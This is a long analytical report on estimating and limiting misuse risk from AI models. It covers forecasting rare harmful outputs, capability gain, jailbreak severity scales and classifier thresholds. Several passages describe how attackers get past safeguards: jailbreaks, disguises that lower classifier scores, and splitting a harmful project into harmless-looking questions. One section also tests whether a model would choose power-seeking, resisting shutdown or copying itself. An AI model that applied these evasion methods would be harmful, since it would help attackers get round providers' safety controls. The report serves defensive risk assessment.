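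The formula gives the same result. The line through the two measured points has a = −5.68 and b = −15.58, and for 100,000 queries the forecast score is −0.72, which converts to a probability of 0.13. With the misprinted sign, the formula would give 0.99. Anyone implementing the method can catch the misprint by checking that the formula reproduces the measured values. For 1,000 queries, the misprinted version gives 0.98 instead of 0.01.

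Jones and colleagues use the forecast quantiles to calculate three measures of risk. The last column applies them to the invented example.

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among n queries | About 0.13 among 100,000 queries |
| Behavior frequency | The share of queries with an elicitation probability above a chosen threshold | About one in 51,000 is above 0.1 |
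| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one harmful answer if someone sends each of n queries once | About 99% for 100,000 queries |

The aggregate risk is high because many moderately risky queries add up. On this forecast, the riskiest 1,000 of the 100,000 queries would produce about five harmful answers in total, even though no single query is likely to succeed. To calculate aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues draw elicitation probabilities at random, from the test results for ordinary queries and from the forecast for extreme ones. They then multiply the queries' chances of failure to get the chance that all of them fail, and subtract that from one.

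If the worst-query risk is high, a provider can look for the few dangerous queries and train the model to refuse them. If only the aggregate risk is high, there may be no particular query to fix, and the provider needs something that lowers the risk across all queries, such as a classifier that checks every answer.

### Results for 19 dangerous substances

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten chemical and nine biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusal training wrote 100,000 queries designed to extract one piece of information. The researchers removed any query that already contained the answer. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the remaining queries to forecast the results for separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared the forecasts with the actual results.

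Most of the experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence. Researchers can calculate this from the model's word probabilities in a single pass, without generating thousands of answers. This measure leaves out every other way of giving the same information, so the figures show how well the method extrapolates but understate the danger. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the pretrained-only versions of both, all now old.

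The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The baseline method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, because they can lead a provider to release a model it should have held back.

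The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A factor of ten is therefore not the worst case. The forecasts improved with larger test sets, so 1,000 queries are much better than 100.

The method had a bigger advantage for behavior frequency, where it was typically off by a factor of six or seven and the baseline was off by a factor of at least 2,000. For aggregate risk in up to 500,000 queries, forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with more than 300 for the baseline.

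In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 complete answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key term for the substance. Forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of only 1.5. The forecasts also correctly predicted 75% of the cases in which no test query had produced a harmful answer more than half the time but a later query did. However, they covered at most 10,000 queries, and an answer can contain a key term without giving correct instructions.

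### A test with 100,000 deployer-style instructions

The method can also help a provider whose model runs inside thousands of other companies' products. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts for imaginary assistants in 21 fields, such as sales and medicine, and in 15 tones, such as patient and authoritative. They gave the model multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power, resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that it chose the bad option.

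Nobody had written these instructions to cause trouble, but some made bad choices more likely. Across individual questions, the forecasts for the worst instructions had an average error of 0.05 in probability, less than half the baseline's. The error rose to 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline, when no instructions in the test had made the model prefer the bad option, which is when a provider most needs a forecast. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers averaged across groups of questions.

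The experiment is useful for a threat model, although a multiple-choice answer is weak evidence of what a model would do with real tools. If one set of instructions in 50,000 makes a model much more permissive, a provider with 50,000 deployers should expect about one product with such instructions, and everyone who uses that product will get the more permissive model.

### When the forecast is too low

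Jones and colleagues did not test adaptive attackers, since all their queries came from one fixed source. They also assumed that real queries would be of the same kind as the test queries. Their forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries but could not check this because generating enough queries would have cost too much.

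A million queries is three orders of magnitude more than a test of 1,000. A service that receives 600,000 harmful queries a day would pass a million on the second day, and its harmful queries over a year would outnumber the test's by more than five orders of magnitude.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on toxic prompts that real users wrote, from the WildChat collection. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, a much milder failure than giving weapons instructions. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tried, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low when they checked it against 2,050 other prompts.

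They trace the error to several causes. Chance affects which queries are in the test, and with only ten points this usually makes the forecast a little too high. That fits the small share of underestimates in the original experiments. The highest scores may also follow a curve instead of a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The most serious error comes from a rare kind of query that the test doesn't include. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but ten billion real prompts will contain about 100. No method can forecast those failures if the model's behavior on common queries reveals little about its behavior on rare ones.

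A forecast based on last month's queries would miss a newly discovered jailbreak, even if thousands of people send it this week.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to predict. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. However, an earlier version of the training made the forecast more accurate while raising the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. A provider using this approach therefore has to check that the model has become safer as well as more predictable. The researchers trained models of at most eight billion parameters, far smaller than those behind the leading services.

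### Measuring small probabilities more cheaply

The forecasting method requires accurate elicitation probabilities. Measuring them by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, because a probability of one in 10,000 requires tens of thousands of samples to measure well.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If an answer is 1,000 times more likely under the unsafe version, it counts as a thousandth of an answer. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, and about 500 were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, so a provider can use it but most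 outside testers can't.

They then used these estimates to forecast risk on new queries. From 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, they closely predicted how likely the other 70% were to include a query above a given level of risk. This was easier than forecasting for a public service, because the unseen set was only about twice as large as the test set, and because the split was random, so rewordings of the same request would usually have appeared in both.

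A tester without access to a model's weights can estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into more likely steps. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those with the most extreme results, and search near them for prompts with more extreme results. They then multiply the shares of prompts that pass each stage to get the probability of the final event. If one in ten passes at each stage, the probability after four stages is one in 10,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. So far they have used it to study excessively long or repetitive answers, not harmful ones. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often a behavior occurs in deployment.

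### Forecasts checked against ChatGPT's traffic

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses real conversations to forecast a model's behavior before release. They take conversations that users had with the model's predecessor, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checks the replies for 20 kinds of bad behavior, including sexual content and deceiving the user. After the release, they run the same grader on real traffic to check the forecasts.

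Over several GPT-5 releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved a behavior in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product.

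The simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model, largely because many of the rates had hardly changed. It was more useful when a rate changed by at least half, and in those cases it predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time.

This method uses real conversations, so it avoids the artificial queries that limit Jones and colleagues' experiments. But it cannot find very rare failures. The researchers note that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. When searching for new kinds of misbehavior, they set a detection threshold of about 0.003%. A behavior just below that threshold could occur almost 90,000 times in a day of three billion messages.

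Simulation can estimate how often common failures occur in ordinary use, while the straight-line method can give a rough warning of rare failures within one kind of harmful query. The simulation left out business accounts, traffic from deployers' products and conversations with attached files, so a provider needs other evidence for those.

### Choosing a number for the threat model

Suppose a service receives 2,000 queries a day that ask for help with a particular weapon, and 3,000 similar test queries have produced no harmful answers. These numbers are invented. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1%, or two harmful answers a day. The team should record this as a limit and write down which queries it tested, because a reader could easily mistake it for a measured rate.

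If the team wants no more than a 5% chance of a single harmful answer in a year, p has to be below about 7 in 100 million. To show this by testing alone, the team would need more than 40 million test queries with no harmful answer. It could instead measure elicitation probabilities on a few thousand queries and extrapolate, but it would have to allow for forecasts that are wrong by a factor of ten or more. It can also repeat the fit on different samples of the test queries. If the forecast changes greatly between samples, the team does not have enough data to rely on it.

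None of these calculations covers a working jailbreak, so the team needs a separate estimate for the days when one is in circulation. The AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak in seven hours that succeeded 89% of the time. If 50 of the 2,000 daily queries use a jailbreak with that success rate, they will produce about 45 harmful answers a day. The total depends mainly on how many people have the jailbreak and how many days the provider takes to stop it. At 45 a day, stopping it in two days instead of ten would prevent about 360 harmful answers.

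## Judging how much harm a successful query does

A team has to judge how much harm a successful query does before it can decide how many it can tolerate, because the same number of harmful answers can do very different amounts of damage. For example, 360 abusive images may hurt 360 people. If 360 curious users each get one piece of advice about a weapon, it may help none of them, but the same 360 pieces may help one determined person a great deal.

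### Four kinds of harm

Some outputs do damage by themselves, most clearly abusive images such as the sexualized pictures that people made of others with Grok in early 2026. Each picture wrongs the person in it, so halving the number roughly halves the harm. The provider should track the total number of successes and the number of people shown, since 100 pictures of one colleague need a different response from one picture each of 100 strangers. The single worst picture is a poor guide to how well the safeguards work, though it may matter most to the police.

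Other answers harm the person who asked. Someone in crisis may learn from the model what dose is fatal, or spend weeks describing a delusion that it keeps agreeing with. The total matters here too, but the provider should count people instead of messages. The average harm can be low even when a few users received a long run of bad replies, so reviewers should also read the worst conversations in full.

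Building a weapon usually takes many correct answers in sequence. Suppose a project has ten steps and the attacker has a 90% chance of getting a usable answer at each one. The chance of getting all ten is 35%, or about one in 1,000 if the chance at each step is 50%. This assumes one try per step. Real attackers can ask again if they notice a mistake, but often they can't tell, because a wrong answer can look as convincing as a right one. The total number of successes is a misleading measure of this kind of harm, because 40 answers that may cover a whole project for one person may be useless when spread over 40 accounts. The provider should instead track the furthest any one person or group has got.

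One answer may be enough to cause serious harm if an attacker can use it directly, such as working code that exploits an unknown flaw in software on millions of computers. Once the attacker has the code, blocking later queries does not take it back. The provider should therefore track the worst successful query and plan around the chance that any such query succeeds.

A single query to an agent can cause harm that takes many steps, because the agent carries out the steps itself and can check whether each one worked. This is easier in computing than in biology, where somebody still has to do the laboratory work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that cyber threats are becoming real faster than others because models train heavily on code and can work directly with code repositories, terminals and networks.

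### Capability gain

A success also matters less if the attacker could have done the same thing without it. Capability gain, also called uplift, is what an answer lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. One way to put a number on it is to compare two chances of carrying out the harm:

capability gain = chance of success with the answer − chance of success with the best alternative

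The expected damage from one harmful answer is then:

expected damage = chance that the person acts on it × capability gain × damage if they succeed

The numbers in these two examples are invented. Suppose half the people who get a fraudulent letter from a model send it, the model's better wording raises their chance of success from 2% to 3%, and each victim loses $1,000. Each answer then adds $5 of expected damage. Now suppose only one in 10,000 people who get help with attacking a widely used program carries out the attack, the help raises their chance of success from 1% to 1.5%, and a successful attack costs $10 billion. Each answer then adds $5,000 of expected damage.

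With these figures, 45 answers a day of the second kind would cost as much on average as 45,000 fraudulent letters, or about $82 million a year. The fraud losses would arrive steadily, but the software attack would cost nothing in most years and $10 billion about once in 120 years. A provider that waited for losses to appear in its records would therefore conclude that the safeguards were working.

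The measured gain depends heavily on which alternative the model is compared with. A search engine finds public information but leaves the reader to judge it, and a textbook is more reliable but takes time and training to use. A weaker language model can explain the textbook. An open-weight model may do almost everything the provider's model does, and its users can remove its refusal training. A team that compares its model only with a search engine will overstate the gain, because attackers in late 2026 have better tools. But it will understate the gain if it assumes an alternative that the attacker couldn't operate or afford. The right comparison is with the best tool the attacker in the threat model would realistically use.

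Officials and Anthropic disagreed over the severity of the jailbreak that led to the temporary withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly used it to make the model find software flaws and write code to exploit them. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic's own tests found that several less capable models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the same demonstrations. If so, the jailbreak added almost no capability beyond what those models already offered. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government called the source of the jailbreak report highly credible. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) described the severity as still contested in late June.

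Providers also use capability gain to decide what to withhold. When a biology classifier stops a request to Fable 5, the service passes it to Claude Opus 5, which knows less biology. The user still gets a reply, and an attacker loses only what the stronger model would have added. Anthropic also aims to block Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find. It aims to let Fable 5 find many of the other flaws, because defenders need to find and fix them.

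Capability gain is the wrong measure for harms to the person asking. Information about suicide methods is easy to find, so a model that supplies it adds almost nothing to what the person could have learned elsewhere. But someone who asks a chatbot may not search anywhere else, and the reply can affect what they do next. Capability gain also works badly for abusive images if the team considers only whether the task was possible before, because skilled people could always fake a photograph, but Grok let anyone do it in seconds.

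### The argument that the information is available elsewhere

Critics argue that strict safeguards achieve little, because a determined attacker can find the same facts in a library or ask a different model, while honest users have to put up with refusals. This argument has become stronger as other models have improved.

Models, including closed ones, differ in how readily they give harmful help, and an attacker can pick the weakest service. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, November 2026) reported results from the testing company Scale AI for 1,849 prompts that sought help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a violating answer to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* put the cost of reliably breaking two closed models,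 Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at under $300 each. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security startup Gray Swan, puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

These figures measure how readily a model answers more than how capable it is. A model that answers every question about a weapon is little use to an attacker if the answers are wrong. Before September 2026, a provider could often reply that the easily available models were also the less capable ones, but that reply is now much weaker in computer security. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) examines GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete software exploits without human guidance. In simulated tests at Anthropic, simple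 techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation separately judged GLM-5.3 to be the open-weight model with the strongest cyber capabilities.

One reply to the availability argument is that an attacker needs more than facts. Someone who wants to rebuild a gearbox can find every fact in a library and still fail. The facts are spread over manuals that disagree, and a model can synthesize them by putting them in order and identifying which manual to trust. The manuals also assume a professional workshop, while a model can tailor the method to the tools in one person's garage. If the gearbox makes a noise that no manual mentions, a model can use a photograph and the person's answers about what changed to suggest what to check next. Such troubleshooting used to require an experienced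 friend. Synthesis, tailoring and troubleshooting could matter more than any secret fact to someone attempting a complicated crime.

This reply works well against the comparison with search engines and textbooks but poorly against the comparison with GLM-5.3, because an open-weight model can also synthesize, tailor and troubleshoot. If an unguarded model is as good as the provider's, the provider's safeguards mainly protect against people who don't know about the alternative, can't run it, or act on impulse. That group may be large, but it does not include organized criminals.

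The stronger reply is that restricting a model gives defenders time to find flaws before attackers have a comparable one. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build such exploits on its own, and released it only to trusted defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before a comparable model was open to everyone. The restriction lost much of its value after about five months, but without it, attackers could have used those flaws in the meantime. A provider with the most capable model has the most to gain from strict safeguards, and has to review them whenever another company catches up.

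The argument is also circular. If every provider dropped its safeguards because the others' were weak, each would help make the others' justification true. A provider can't fix this alone, but it should avoid citing a rival's weak safeguards as a permanent reason for having weak ones itself.

### A trial with 153 novices and a warning about Fable 5

The best way to measure capability gain is to compare how often people succeed with the model and with only the alternative. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or both the internet and leading language models. The participants spent the summer of 2025 in a real laboratory, attempting tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus.

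The models made no significant difference to completing the core tasks. About four people succeeded with models (5.2%) and about five without (6.6%). The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain each difference. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit, such as a fivefold one, but not a doubling.

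Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) stated that Fable 5 could give significant uplift to someone developing a biological weapon, meaning capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". Both findings can be true, although they seem opposed.

The trial used different models from Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public about a year later, a long time in this field. It also tested novices, who may fail because of shaky hands or a contaminated dish, and better text can't fully replace practice. An experienced biologist already has the practical skills and may lack one piece of specialist knowledge. Anthropic says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and it mentions state weapons programs among the actors that such a model could help. A model that does little for a beginner could therefore still help a professional a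 lot.

Hong and colleagues counted what people managed to do in a laboratory, while Anthropic relied on assessments of what its model can do and gave no figure for the uplift. The trial is better evidence about novices, but the assessments cover a more relevant model. Neither measures what a novice could do with Fable 5, so a large provider should not use the trial to drop novices with expert jailbreaks from its threat model. A deployer whose product runs on a model from 2025 has a better reason to cite the trial. Any estimate of capability gain should state which model it covers, who used it, for what task, and what they would have used instead.

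### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Companies and governments also need to compare jailbreaks so they know which to fix first. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with computer attacks. It developed the draft with partners in Glasswing, the program that gave defenders access to Mythos. The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10.

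The CJS scale has five levels. CJS-0 is for informational findings only, and levels 1 to 4 are for low, medium, high and critical severity. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant four, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one. A team should therefore not average the levels or count two medium findings as one critical finding.

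The level comes from scores on four axes, which the assessor adds together.

| Axis | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth: how many different attack tasks it works on | It works on one vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
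| Ease of weaponization: how much effort turns the known technique into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works with one prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The assessor first judges capability gain. If it is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or famous it is. The reliability of the output also affects the score. If a jailbroken model reports 50 possible flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to find the two, so the score is lower.

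Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows computer security, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker has to be at using language models. A jailbreak that needs 40 careful attempts but then produces an exploit that would have taken an expert a month scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behavior across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common way to attack website databases, is rated CJS-0 if it comes from an ordinary tutorial.

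Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Adding up four scores can badly understate some dangers. For example, a jailbreak that works on only one piece of software and is known to just one researcher scores zero for breadth and discoverability, but it might produce an unknown critical flaw in a program that half the world's companies run. Anthropic lists this kind of output as a reason to raise the level, along with weaknesses that will take a long time to fix and jailbreaks that become more dangerous when combined with others. Because the level can't be lowered, a company can't use this discretion to play down an embarrassing finding, although it may still influence the original four scores.

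### Log4Shell in 2021 and now

Capability gain changes over time, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw was in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs relied on to record their activity.

Suppose a jailbroken model had found the Log4Shell flaw that month, when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have had a way into a large share of the world's servers before anyone could repair them. If a jailbroken model produced the same output about the same code today, the capability gain would be zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. The scoring would stop there, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

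A severity score therefore needs a date. In June 2026, assessors might have given a jailbreak for building exploits a high score for capability gain. After the release of GLM-5.3, the same jailbreak would probably score lower, because an attacker could get similar help from a model that anyone can download. Scores can also rise: if a researcher keeps a technique secret in July and someone posts it in August, its discoverability score goes from zero to the maximum. A team should rescore its open findings when a technique leaks or a strong open-weight model appears.

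A falling score means that one company's jailbreak makes less difference, which can be bad news if the reason is that attackers everywhere have become more capable. The scale helps a provider decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the internet has become.

### Criticism and rival scales

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, called the four axes a solid foundation but objected that they leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak matters far more in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. Security teams had the same problem with CVSS, which rates a flaw without considering whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected machine is exposed. The newsletter cites research that found fixing flaws by CVSS score alone was no better than picking them at random. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced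 CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with a method that gives more weight to context. A deployer should therefore treat a published CJS level as a starting point and adjust the priority according to the tools and data its product can reach.

The newsletter also questioned whether AI companies should own a scale that rates their own products, and preferred that an independent body such as OWASP own it. Its author helped found OWASP's competing scoring project, but the concern has other support. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, complains that companies listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings and decide alone how quickly to fix the problems.

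CNAS proposed four axes a few days before Anthropic's scale appeared. Universality, unlocks and diffusion roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for a single message, a longer conversation or an agent on a long task. Anthropic's scale has no direct equivalent of depth, which matters because a jailbreak that fails after one reply is much less useful for directing an agent.

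0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 and can rank them in almost the opposite order from Anthropic's scale. It gives 40% of the weight to how many companies and models a technique affects, 30% to how many subjects it works on, and 30% to how dangerous the output is. A technique that worked on every model and subject but produced only harmless text would score 7, though it would be CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale. One that produced extremely dangerous output, but on only one subject out of ten and one model out of ten, from one company out of five, would score about 4. The 0DIN score is useful for finding weaknesses that many companies share, but a provider that used it to set priorities could work on the harmless jailbreak before the dangerous one.

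In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style rating system. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria are close to Anthropic's, so the industry may be settling on one approach. A shared scale would make scores from different companies easier to compare, though the companies would still be rating themselves.

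### Harmful projects split into harmless questions

All these scales rate jailbreaks, but some attackers don't need one. They can divide a harmful project into questions that students, hobbyists or professionals ask every day. The model answers because each question is harmless by itself. The attacker then puts the answers together somewhere the provider can't see.

A safeguard that scores one query at a time is unlikely to catch a harmful project split into questions that each seem low-risk. Suppose a classifier rates danger from 0 to 10 and blocks anything above 7. If a project consists of 12 questions that each rate 2, all 12 pass. Adding the scores together doesn't solve the problem. It could block a nursing student who asks 12 similar questions in an evening, and Pratap and colleagues showed that attackers can stay under such a running total. An attacker can also spread the questions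 over several days, accounts or companies.

Splitting a project also distorts the earlier steps of a threat model. Reviewers who read a random sample of messages will mark each piece as harmless, so the estimated base rate leaves these projects out. In a laboratory test, the answer to each piece counts as a correct answer to a legitimate question. The capability gain from each answer alone is close to zero, even if the 12 answers together would save the attacker months of work.

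The method has drawbacks for the attacker. Dividing the project sensibly and noticing wrong answers both require knowledge of the project, which favors experts over novices, although a novice might get help with the planning from an open-weight model. Hiding the purpose also makes the model less useful, because it can't tailor its advice to an undisclosed goal or troubleshoot the project as a whole. As soon as the attacker explains more to get better help, the request begins to look harmful.

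To judge the risk, a team has to score the answers as a set. It can ask an expert to pursue a harmful project using only innocent-looking questions, then have a second expert assess what someone with all the answers could do that they couldn't do before. Oathout and colleagues recommend scoring the request separately from the output, and having cyber experts judge what a coding agent has built. The expert review is especially useful here because a dozen ordinary requests for code can produce working malware, and the finished program is easier to recognize than the plan behind it.

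## Choosing how much to block when most queries are harmless

Any safeguard strict enough to stop most harmful queries will also stop some harmless ones. Because harmless queries are so much more common, they can make up nearly everything the safeguard stops. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a service receives 2.5 billion messages a day and one in 100,000 is harmful, or 25,000 in total. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore catches 24,750 harmful messages and misses 250, but it also flags about 2.5 million harmless ones, so only about 1% of the messages it flags are harmful.

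The share of flags that are right is the classifier's precision, which depends on three numbers:

precision = b × r ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, r is the recall, and f is the false-positive rate (the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags). The table shows how the result changes as the classifier improves.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
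|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 250 | 2.5 million | 1% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 25 | 2.5 million | 1% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 250 | 250,000 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 0.01% | 25 | 250,000 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 250 | 25,000 | 50% |

Cutting false positives tenfold spares more than two million harmless messages a day but does nothing to stop attackers. Ordinary users would not notice a tenfold cut in misses, though it could matter a great deal if the missed messages are about weapons. For half of the flagged messages to be harmful, the false-positive rate must be about as low as the base rate. A provider that has measured its own base rates will therefore find that the same classifier's flags are correct much more often for common harms. If one message in 1,000 were harmful, half of the messages flagged by the classifier in the first row would be harmful.

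### What a wrong block costs

The classifier in the first row flags 101 harmless messages for every harmful one it finds. Whether blocking all 102 is worthwhile depends on how much damage the harmful one would do. In the invented examples used earlier to explain capability gain, an answer that helped someone attack a widely used program caused $5,000 of expected damage, and a fraudulent letter caused $5. Suppose each wrong block costs a user $1 in lost time. Blocking is then worthwhile for the attack, where it costs users $101 to prevent $5,000 of damage, but not for the letter, where it costs them $101 to prevent $5.

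The team should judge each change to the threshold by the extra messages it blocks, because a good overall average can hide a bad change. If the team lowers the threshold, the classifier starts to block messages that look less suspicious than any it blocked before. Suppose this stops another 100 harmful messages and another million harmless ones. The classifier now blocks 141 harmless messages for each harmful one overall, which still looks worthwhile if stopping a harmful message is worth $5,000. But the change cost users $10,000 for each extra harmful message it stopped, twice what stopping that message was worth.

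The users who are wrongly blocked are also usually not the people the blocks protect. A provider can easily count the attacks it stopped, but it may not notice the wrong blocks, because a user who gets a refusal may just leave.

### The safety margin

A safety margin is a band of probably harmless queries that a provider deliberately sets its classifier to block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes in detail how this works in computer security. Some requests are clearly harmless and others are clearly dangerous, such as one for a chain of software exploits. Between them are dual-use requests, which could help either an attacker or a defender. Anthropic blocks the dangerous and dual-use requests, plus a band of very likely harmless requests next to them, so only requests that look clearly safe get through.

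Setting the blocking threshold well below the scores of dangerous requests gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 10, a dangerous request scores 9, and an attacker finds a disguise that lowers the score by 3. The disguised request scores 6, so it gets through if the classifier blocks only requests above 7. Lowering the threshold to 4 would block this request and force the attacker to find a better disguise. Real jailbreaks do not lower every score by the same amount.

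Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by severity. A minor jailbreak unblocks a request inside the margin, which was probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific dangerous behavior, and universal jailbreaks are the most serious. A wide margin makes some reported jailbreaks less alarming, because the attacker may have obtained only something blocked as a precaution. A provider whose safeguards have just been bypassed has an incentive to make this argument, so a reviewer should check what the model produced.

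### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

Anthropic calls its method Constitutional Classifiers. The constitution is a set of written rules that set out what content a classifier should block and what it should allow. Staff use the rules to develop examples for training the classifier. When the policy changes, they can rewrite the rules, produce new examples and retrain the classifier without retraining the main model. Anthropic had long used classifiers to block a narrow selection of requests related to biological weapons, and it extended the approach for Claude Fable 5.

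Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes the version for computer security, which works in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to computer security. A separate language model examines those conversations, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block. To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, and then repeatedly added attacks generated by its own automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by agents, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

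Using two stages can save computing and reduce false positives. In the invented service, suppose the probe passes 1% of all traffic, or 25 million messages, to a larger model, including 99.5% of the harmful messages. About one in 1,000 of the messages passed on is harmful, compared with one in 100,000 of all traffic. If the larger model catches 99.5% of the harmful messages it reads and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the system finds about 24,750 harmful messages and flags about 250,000 harmless ones. That matches the third row of the table, although neither stage is very precise and the larger model reads only 1% of the traffic. The larger model's 1% false positive rate is hard to achieve because the harmless messages it reads are the ones that already look suspicious.

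On Anthropic's test set of harmful cyber requests, Fable 5.1's classifiers scored about as high as the test can measure. Testers who try to get around the classifiers provide better evidence:

- For the original Fable 5, Anthropic reported on its launch page that more than 1,000 hours of testing in a public bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak. The AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief test.
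- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.
- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and could not get anything that an attacker could turn into a weapon.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for two of 100 dual-use queries and none of 100 harmful ones.

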